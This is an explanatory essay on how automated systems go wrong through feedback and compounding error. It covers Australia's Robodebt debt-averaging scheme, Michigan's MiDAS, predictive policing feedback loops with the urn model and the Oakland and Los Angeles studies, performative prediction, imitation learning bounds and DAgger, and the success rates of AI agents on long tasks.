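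People paid debts they did not owe, sometimes because they felt unable to challenge the government, and the Department of Human Services recorded the payments as recovered overpayments. It also used three private debt collection firms, which it paid A$11.6 million between 2015 and 2021. The firms earned commission on what they recovered, whether or not the debt was real.

The government had already counted on the savings. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the package that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Stopping the scheme would have created a budget shortfall, and the Royal Commission concluded that stopping was never an option within the department.

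Some people who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many decisions against averaging at the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the scheme continued for everyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing important rulings of this kind and making sure senior officials saw them.

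Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government consented to orders in her favour. The orders stated that averaged income alone is not enough to establish a debt, according to a Senate report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022).

### Would better testing have helped?

Recalculating a random sample of debts from payslips would have been a simple test of accuracy. Even if only one debt in five were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 30 cases would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. At the error rate Human Services found in 2014, a handful of cases would have been enough to reveal the problem.

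The sample would have needed to include people who never replied. Those who sent in payslips gave staff a chance to correct the calculation, so their final debts were probably more accurate, and a test limited to them would have made the scheme look better than it was. For people who didn't reply, staff would have had to get records from employers or banks, which is slow but manageable for 30 people.

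A legal review would have taken even less work, because a lawyer needed only a description of the rule. It would have checked whether the debts were lawful, which is a separate question from whether averaging was accurate. The government would have needed a lawful basis for each debt even if averaging had been right in most cases, and Parliament could have legalised averaging without making it more accurate.

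By the end of 2014, the two departments had in effect done both tests, with bad results each time. A third such test would probably not have changed the outcome, because the people who received the results wanted the scheme to go ahead and could withhold the results from those who might have stopped it. If the Cabinet committee had seen the 95% figure and the legal advice, it would at least have had to decide openly whether to change the law or drop averaging.

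Several of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem:

- Proposals to Cabinet should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question.
- Departments should document the assumptions behind their estimates of savings, so that the finance department can test them.
- Government should publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine.
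- Government should consider creating or expanding a body with the power to audit such systems.
- New schemes should go through specific tests focused on the people they affect.

Publishing the rule might have been the most effective of these. Anyone could then have tried the arithmetic in the example above on a casual worker or a student with a summer job. A legal duty to test, such as Canada's, would also have made it harder to launch the scheme without evidence, but the value of such a duty depends on who sees the results.

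The government accepted 56 recommendations, in full or in principle. O'Brien and Chen note that it also acknowledged the recommendations would not be enough by themselves to prevent a similar scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman are now in place.

### The people affected and their compensation

Estimates of the number of people affected vary. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report, reported A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. About 381,000 of them faced demands to repay almost A$752 million in total. The government's 2023 statement on the inquiry referred to more than 500,000 victims (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

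These figures cover debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. The government had no proper basis to claim the A$1.73 billion, but it may have overcharged people by less than that, because some of them had probably received too much. Nobody knows how much real overpayment the scheme found.

The Royal Commission found that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money" and made many of them feel like criminals. It also heard from the mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides. By July 2017 the minister for human services knew that two families had named the scheme as a factor in a relative's death, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

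In May 2020 the government promised to refund every debt based on averaging. It eventually returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million in compensation.

The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and other costs, the settlement totals A$548.5 million, which brings the government's total bill to more than A$2.4 billion.

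The claimants should receive the money before the end of 2026. In September the government announced legislation to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced a person's benefits. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action is still disputing its own share and went to the appeals court in August.

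### Michigan's MiDAS

In the US, Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS checked claimants' records for mismatches, sent questionnaires to those it flagged, and could automatically issue a finding of fraud against anyone who did not answer in time. People who later sued the state alleged that the software also spread their quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of each quarter. The penalties were harsher than in Australia, with fines of up to four times the supposed overpayment.

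The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. The review figure excludes ordinary claims and fraud findings in which staff took part, so it is not an error rate for all claimants. Michigan counted fraud accusations that it should not have made, whereas Australia's 95% covers every debt that differed from the manual calculation, even slightly.

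## Predictive policing: a model fed by its own patrols

Predictive policing software recalculates its forecasts from the latest crime records, whereas Robodebt's averaging rule stayed the same throughout the scheme. Earlier forecasts can therefore distort later ones. Police send patrols where the records show the most crime, and the offences those patrols record go into the next forecast. Offences that only a patrol would have noticed go unrecorded in streets without one.

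The best-known product came from PredPol, a US company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Its software marked areas about 150 metres square on a map for officers to visit when they had time. Officers could ignore this advice, but a feedback loop can form whenever they follow it.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula behind the forecasts, which resembles one that seismologists use for aftershocks:

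λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the forecast crime rate in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's usual rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a rate set by ω. The formula has no term for how often police patrol the box, so extra patrols that find more crime raise the forecast just as a real rise in crime would.

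### The Oakland simulation

Testing whether police records are misleading requires an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

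They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This result did not depend on a feedback loop, because the algorithm's predictions did not affect the records.

In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and those for other areas grew increasingly wide compared with the run without the extra crimes. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure because they had no measurement of how many more crimes a patrol finds. With a smaller figure, the gap would presumably have grown more slowly.

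### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this behaviour with a simple mathematical model. A town has two districts, A and B, and one patrol. An urn holds a red ball for each past crime record from A and a black ball for each one from B. Every day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
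2. Send the patrol to A if the ball was red, or to B if it was black.
3. The patrol finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A, or λ_B in district B.
4. If it finds one, add another ball of the colour drawn.

The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. In the model, patrols find crime at exactly the true rate in both districts, an assumption that favors the software.

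Suppose first that the two rates are equal, so that half the patrols should go to each district. The urn's long-run share of red balls is instead a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, the long-run share will usually be between 50% and 70% red. More days of patrols do not correct for the starting records. Police who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

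Now suppose that a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the patrols are split evenly at first, B produces 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, which raises its share of patrols again. B's share keeps rising until, in the long run, the model sends every patrol there.

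That result describes the urn's final state, which can take a very long time to reach. Starting from 100 records in each district, B would typically need trillions of new records to reach a 90% share if the police kept every record, because the old ones dilute the new. Real systems discard old records, which lets the drift go much faster. PredPol's software, for example, used the previous 365 days of records in Los Angeles. A larger difference between the districts also speeds up the drift.

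### Why residents' reports help

Police also learn of crimes from residents who call them. These reports come from both districts every day, wherever the patrol is, so balls are still added to the urn for a district with no patrols. This keeps the district's chance of being patrolled from falling to zero.

The reports do not remove the error, because the patrol still adds its own finds to them, and only in the district it visits. With equal weight on the two kinds of record, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B a long-run share of about 53.6% in the example above, which is much better than 100% but still higher than the correct 52.4%.

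How much residents' reports help depends on the true rates, the weight the software gives each kind of record, and whether people in both districts report crime equally often, as the model assumes. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports will also be misleading.

### Tests with Oakland's numbers

Ensign and colleagues next ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They used the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents and set the starting numbers of balls to the districts' past records, 609 and 379. Estimated drug use gave daily rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents, so the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols (3.69/6.51). They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory.

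The simulation ran 1,000 times, with each run covering 1,000 days. When the model was updated only with incidents that patrols found, the runs converged on sending all patrols to the first district. A second test paired the first district with a randomly chosen one that had only seven past records. The randomly chosen district had an estimated 2.36 incidents a day, nearly two-thirds of the first district's rate, so its seven records gave little indication of how much drug use there was.

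| First district compared with | Correct share of patrols | Patrol finds only | Finds and reports, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest district | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Random district | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

The last column comes from putting the Oakland rates into the formula for the long-run share. It agrees with simulations by Ensign and colleagues, in which adding residents' reports reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

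### Correcting for the patrols

A district with more patrols will yield more records, so the remedy is to count each of its records for less. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that the patrol goes to A and B on a given day. The chance of a new record from A is p_A × λ_A, which mixes the crime rate with the patrol rate. Ensign and colleagues' correction is to draw a second ball whenever the patrol finds a crime, and keep the record only if the two balls differ in colour. The chances then become:

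- for A, p_A × λ_A × p_B
- for B, p_B × λ_B × p_A

Both contain p_A × p_B, which cancels when one compares them. New records therefore arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, as they should.

Suppose district A gets 90% of 1,000 patrols, district B gets the rest, and both have a 10% crime rate. Patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each and discards the other 82. Dividing each count by the chance that a patrol goes to that district also corrects the imbalance but uses every record, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. Survey statisticians have long used this second method, inverse-probability weighting, which is also used to evaluate new policies from logged data.

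In the Oakland tests, the corrected urn appeared to converge on the right shares. Residents' reports do not need to be discounted this way, because they do not depend on where the patrols go.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm, leaving the algorithm unchanged. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct rates. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct split. The correction was still needed when the records included residents' reports.

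The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, because weighting cannot make up for records that do not exist. Liu and colleagues set the same condition for learning from any recorded decisions. In the simulation, a weighted coin toss chose the district, so both always had a chance. PredPol's software in Los Angeles instead listed the 20 highest-scoring boxes for each shift. To use the correction, a department would have had to add some randomness to that selection.

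HunchLab, a competing product, took a cruder approach. Its maker's chief executive said the software tried to space out its predictions so that patrols would not concentrate on one neighbourhood, according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020). Spacing out predictions produces records from more places, but the forecasts still need correcting for how often police visit each place.

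### How far the model applies

The urn model has only two districts and assumes that patrols never deter crime. If patrols do prevent crime, they will find less of it in places they visit often, which counteracts the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if recorded crime does not follow true crime, and there is good evidence that it often does not.

Whether the result for unequal rates is a failure also depends on what police are trying to achieve. A department that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send every patrol to the 11% district, at least until offenders noticed. The result is a failure if patrols should be proportional to crime, the goal Ensign and colleagues chose. With equal rates, the model can send most patrols to one district only because of its starting records, which is hard to defend under either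 goal.

PredPol rejected the criticism, saying that its algorithm used no data on race and that this eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations (The Markup, 2021). But Lum and Isaac's simulation used no racial data either, and the location of past arrests was enough to produce the disparity.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom founded the company, give a stronger reply in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*. They point out that most systems of this kind forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, rather than drug offences that police discover, so any loop would lead patrols towards places where residents call for help. They accept that pessimism may be warranted if a system relies on arrests or on offences that police pursue at their discretion.

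Lum had already answered a similar objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. She wrote that the Oakland data included crime reports that led to no arrest, and that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. She accepted that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, which is much harder to find for burglary.

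The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both expect a feedback loop when a system learns mainly from crimes that patrols discover. For burglary and car theft, where most records come from victims, even the urn model predicts a much smaller error.

### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's method in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the software and a human analyst each prepared a map with 20 boxes for a shift. A random draw decided which map the officers received, and they did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions and looked at burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

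They also ran silent tests, another name for shadow mode, in which officers did not see the predictions being tested. In one Los Angeles division, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the relevant crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. In two divisions of the police force in Kent, England, the software's boxes contained 9.8% compared with the analyst's 6.8% in one, and 6.8% compared with 4.0% in the other. The software was clearly better at forecasting recorded crime in these places, though both methods missed more than 90% of it.

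The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. On days when officers were given its map, more patrol time in the boxes was associated with less crime, an estimated 7.4% less at average patrol levels. The figure for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the software's effect was greater. The draw randomised only the maps, not patrol time. Officers visited boxes when they had spare time, and they probably had less of it on days with a lot of crime. This could produce the same pattern even if the patrols prevented no crime.

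Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial breakdown of arrests between software days and analyst days. The analysts worked from the same police records as the software, so the comparison does not show whether either was fair. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days. They were no higher as a proportion of reported crime, but a system that learned from arrests would still have received about twice as many records from its own boxes.

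The trials were not designed to detect a feedback loop. Records from software days and analyst days went into the same database, and the longest trial lasted about eight months. In the Los Angeles division with the silent test, the software's boxes contained 3.9% of the relevant crimes on days when officers had its map, compared with 4.7% on days when they had the analyst's. If a strong loop had existed, patrols would have added many records of their own, and the share should have been higher on the software's days, although a difference this small could easily be chance. The software did keep returning to the same places, with 62% of its boxes unchanged after 30 days, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Either lasting hotspots or a loop would have that effect. Mohler and colleagues suggested adding patrol times to future models to account for a loop.

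Five of the seven people who ran the trials had ties to PredPol as founders or advisers. Independent evidence was slow to appear. In 2019 the Los Angeles police's inspector general found that the department's data were inadequate for judging how specific programmes affected crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

### An accidental silent trial in Plainfield

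Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but said they never used it to direct patrols, so the city was a useful place to check the software's accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with reported crimes, leaving out the few predicted areas that officers had happened to visit. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and time. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

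Those percentages make the software look worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 relevant crimes in nearly ten months. Even if every crime had matched a prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. That is still not very useful to a police force choosing which of 80 boxes to visit.

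The audit also suggests the loop may often have been weak because police did not follow the software. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and the company that hired its engineers said it had not bought the crime prediction code, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

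### Performative prediction

The same problem arises wherever a forecast changes what it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general theory of it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a model and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once people use it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, then a model θ* is stable when

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

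A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data do not shift too much when the model changes.

A stable model can still be wrong. In the urn, let x be the share of patrols that go to A. The share of new records from A is then λ_A x / (λ_A x + λ_B(1 − x)), and the split is stable if this equals x. With equal crime rates, every split is stable. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the only stable splits send all patrols to one district, so the correct split is not stable. Sending all patrols to A is stable because nobody is in B to find the higher rate.

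*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can perform far worse than the best available one, and gave conditions under which developers can search for the best one directly. To do this, developers must know or estimate how the model changes the data, which past records alone may not reveal.

### Why past records cannot expose the loop

Developers usually test a forecasting model on held-out data, which are records they kept out of its training. A police department might train on January to November and test on December. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A has received 90% of the patrols all year. If patrols are the only source of records, about 90% of the records will come from A in every month, including December. A model that puts 90% of crime in A will score almost perfectly on the test, while one that correctly puts half in each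 district will fail. Holding out more months would not help, because their records come from the same uneven patrols.

A silent trial has a similar weakness, because it still compares the new forecasts with whatever the existing patrols and residents recorded.

Simulation can reveal the fault before any officer acts on a forecast. The developers set the true crime rates, let the model choose patrols, feed the results back into it and see whether it recovers those rates. They can also repeat the test with different starting records. If the final forecasts differ although the true rates are the same, the starting records are still affecting them. These tests need only an ordinary computer, but they cannot show how strong the loop will be in a real city, because that depends on how officers and residents behave.

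A department could measure part of that by assigning a small share of patrols at random and analysing their records separately. In the example, if the rate was 10% in both districts, 200 random patrols in each would find about 20 crimes per district, whereas the model would imply nine times as many in A as in B. An error that large would be obvious. But telling a rate of 10% from one of 11% would take roughly 15,000 patrols in each district, so small distortions would probably go unnoticed.

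Some randomly assigned patrols will go to places with little crime when they might have prevented an offence elsewhere. They also correct only for where officers go. If officers search more people in one district than in the other, they will find more crime there even when their patrols are randomly assigned.

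## Copying an expert driver: errors over long tasks

A predictive policing forecast may take months to go wrong, but a driving policy can go wrong within a single trip because its steering determines which part of the road it must handle next.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a policy on recordings of an expert driver, trains it to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. The expert stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain thousands of small corrections there and no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. A single mistake can put the car on the verge, where the policy's next action is little better than a guess and may take the car further off the road.

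### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, measured in situations the expert meets. Let H be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The policy's extra cost over the whole trip, compared with the expert's, is then at most about

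min{H, εH²}

With an error rate of 0.001 and a trip of 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100², or 10. If each error spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. Doubling the trip to 200 steps quadruples the bound to 40. From 1,000 steps onwards, the bound is H, the number of steps in the trip, so it no longer rules out every step being spoiled.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal version of the proof. Until its first error, the policy encounters only situations the expert would have encountered, so its chance of an error at each step is ε. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which the car never recovers and every remaining step costs 1. The chance of an error at some point in the trip is roughly εH, and on average about half the trip remains when the first error happens, so the expected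 cost is about εH²/2. In the example the exact figure is 4.9, which is about half the bound and 49 times the figure from simple addition.

### DAgger: practising with the expert watching

More recordings of good driving do little for a policy that has never seen the verge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting examples where the policy actually goes. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

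1. The expert drives, and the developers record each situation and the expert's action.
2. They train a policy to copy those actions.
3. The policy drives, sometimes with the expert taking over for a random share of the steps.
4. For every situation that comes up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
5. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

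Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. The policy was a simple linear formula that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more training laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and the policy could not learn from them how to recover from mistakes. A policy trained with an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

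The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its examples never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those situations and later policies learned to escape. The best version covered an average distance of about 3,030 on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long.

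In that version, the expert took half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Without this help the score was slightly lower, at 2,980, possibly because many of the early examples showed Mario stuck in the same place.

DAgger made less difference in a handwriting recognition test. The policy identified the letters of each word one at a time, using its previous prediction to help with the next. Its accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. An early error probably mattered less here because it changed only a small part of the policy's next input and did not affect the image of the next letter.

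Mistakes during training do little harm in both games. A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, whereas an unfinished policy on a public road could hurt someone. The expert's labels may also be worse than their driving. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that an expert who isn't controlling the car loses the direct feedback that normally guides their actions.

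### Whether the driver can recover

DAgger's advantage depends on how much one wrong action adds to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is the largest such increase, Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the extra penalty is at most about uεH. If the expert can steer back from any slip within three steps, u is about 3, and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. Here ε covers the situations that arise during practice, which may be harder than those the expert normally meets, so the actual improvement may be smaller.

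If a slip sends the car over a cliff, u is close to H and the bound is quadratic again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows the same thing with small worked examples. When recovery takes k steps, DAgger can keep the cost to around kεH. Behaviour cloning can still reach εH² even when a single correct action would be enough to recover, because it may never have seen that action. Where no recovery is possible, every method can reach εH². Liu, Xu and their co-authors note that mistakes are often unrecoverable in risky settings, which are also the settings where a developer would most want the better bound.

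Rajaraman and colleagues proved a stronger negative result. For any learning method, there is some problem on which the expected loss is at least proportional to

|S|H² / N

where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the method can question the expert during N practice runs, as DAgger does. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action would lead. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

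The worst case is a problem designed to make mistakes permanent, but mistakes on most roads are easier to correct. The theorem still means that a developer who claims slower error growth has to explain what makes their problem easier.

Knowing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the situation, helps. If the effect of turning the wheel is known, a policy that has left the road can plan a way back even if no expert demonstrated the manoeuvre. Rajaraman and colleagues devised a method that uses this knowledge to reduce the growth in error from H² to H^(3/2). For 100 steps, that replaces a factor of 10,000 with one of 1,000. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no method can do better in general. A good simulator can supply the dynamics, but the theorem assumes that they are exactly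 right.

### Good and bad demonstrations

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than commonly believed. They used the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train most language models. If the policy gives probability p to the action the expert took, its penalty is log(1/p). The sum of these penalties over a demonstration measures how well the policy predicts the whole run.

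When the policy is trained with this loss, the chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and does not depend on the length of the run, H. A departure can add at most H to the policy's loss, so the expected loss grows in proportion to H, not H². If the task is pass or fail, the loss need not grow with H at all. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of up to 500 and 300 steps respectively, the cloned policies' normalised losses were no worse on longer runs.

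The result is consistent with the worst case above because Foster and colleagues assume that one rule applies at every step, so an example from step 5 also helps at step 50. If each step can have its own unrelated rule, the quadratic rate returns. Their main analysis also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The last condition often fails in driving, since a human driver may notice things that the car's sensors miss.

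*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, taking the intended action with probability 1 − η and some other action with probability η. The learner must match the intended actions. If it has only recordings of the expert, the number it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), which is exponential in the task length H.

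If an expert slips on 5% of steps, about one in 170 of its 100-step demonstrations contains no slips, compared with about one in 28,500 of its 200-step demonstrations. If the learner can instead ask the same expert what to do in situations the learner reaches itself, the number of practice runs it needs generally grows only as roughly H², where H is the number of steps in the task. Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training language models to add 31 numbers and to solve school maths problems. Practice with the teacher worked much better than copying its recorded answers when the teacher made errors, and about equally well when it did not.

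### When actions are continuous

Many of these results suit actions chosen from a list, such as "left" or "right". A steering angle can take any value, so even a good policy will differ slightly from the expert at almost every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that tiny differences between the learner's actions and the expert's can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's corrections stabilise one but would destabilise the other, so a smooth policy that copies the expert closely will make small errors grow in at least one of them.

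In a deliberately difficult simulation, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy. The errors without control were larger at first but did not accumulate.

The theorem covers smooth policies that respond only to the current situation and use at most a simple kind of randomness. Some common robotics methods fall outside it. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. Another method is to collect expert data from a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

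Chunking may reduce compounding error partly because the policy reacts less to its own latest error. In the analysis in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a policy that still decides at every step, but predicts the expert's action from an earlier situation, reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the usual explanation, which is that chunking shortens the horizon because a policy that decides every eight steps makes an eighth as many decisions. With either method, a car will also react later to a pedestrian.

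Replanning more often does not guarantee recovery either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately introduced an action error, frequent replanning often stopped the error from clearly growing but rarely made it clearly shrink. The paper recommends training policies on disturbances if developers want them to recover, since ordinary imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

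### AI agents on long tasks

Like a driving policy, an AI agent that fixes software takes many steps, each of which depends on what it did before. It searches files, edits code and runs commands. If it edits the wrong file early on, it may spend the rest of the task on a problem it created.

A common estimate of success on long tasks assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of success over H steps is then p^H, which falls toward zero as H grows if p is below 1. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

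| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which half of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

By the same formula, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks minor in a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give the false impression that progress in language models is slowing.

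Sinha and colleagues also tested whether mistakes come from poor reasoning or poor execution. They gave models the knowledge and the plan needed for a long task, so the models only had to follow the plan. Models still failed when simple tasks became longer. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Long inputs alone did not explain this effect, and it persisted in larger models. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced it.

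Self-conditioning means that the steps are not independent, but how much this matters depends on the task. If one error is fatal, later errors make no difference and the chance of success is still 37%. If the task can tolerate a few errors, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the first one, the agent will make about 2.5 errors in 100 steps on average, compared with 1 if the steps were independent.

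Self-correction counteracts the build-up of errors. For example, an agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the fault. If it catches nine out of ten errors before they do damage, a 1% error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%. As in driving, this only works when mistakes are recoverable, and an AI agent that deletes live data may be unable to undo the damage.

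Developers can also train agents to recover. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to two small language models that fix software faults, with a larger model as the teacher. A random draw determined whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. The teacher also supplied its preferred action on every turn, even when the student acted.

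On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, the two students fixed 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. That method already trained the student on situations it had reached itself, so the gain probably came from the teacher keeping early attempts on course. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the advantage was only one task for the smaller model and three for the larger, which could easily be chance.

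### METR's time horizons as a check

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has data that can test the simple formula. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

If a model failed at a constant rate λ per minute of task length, its success on a task of length t would be e^(−λt). The ratio of the two horizons would then be the same for every model:

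ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

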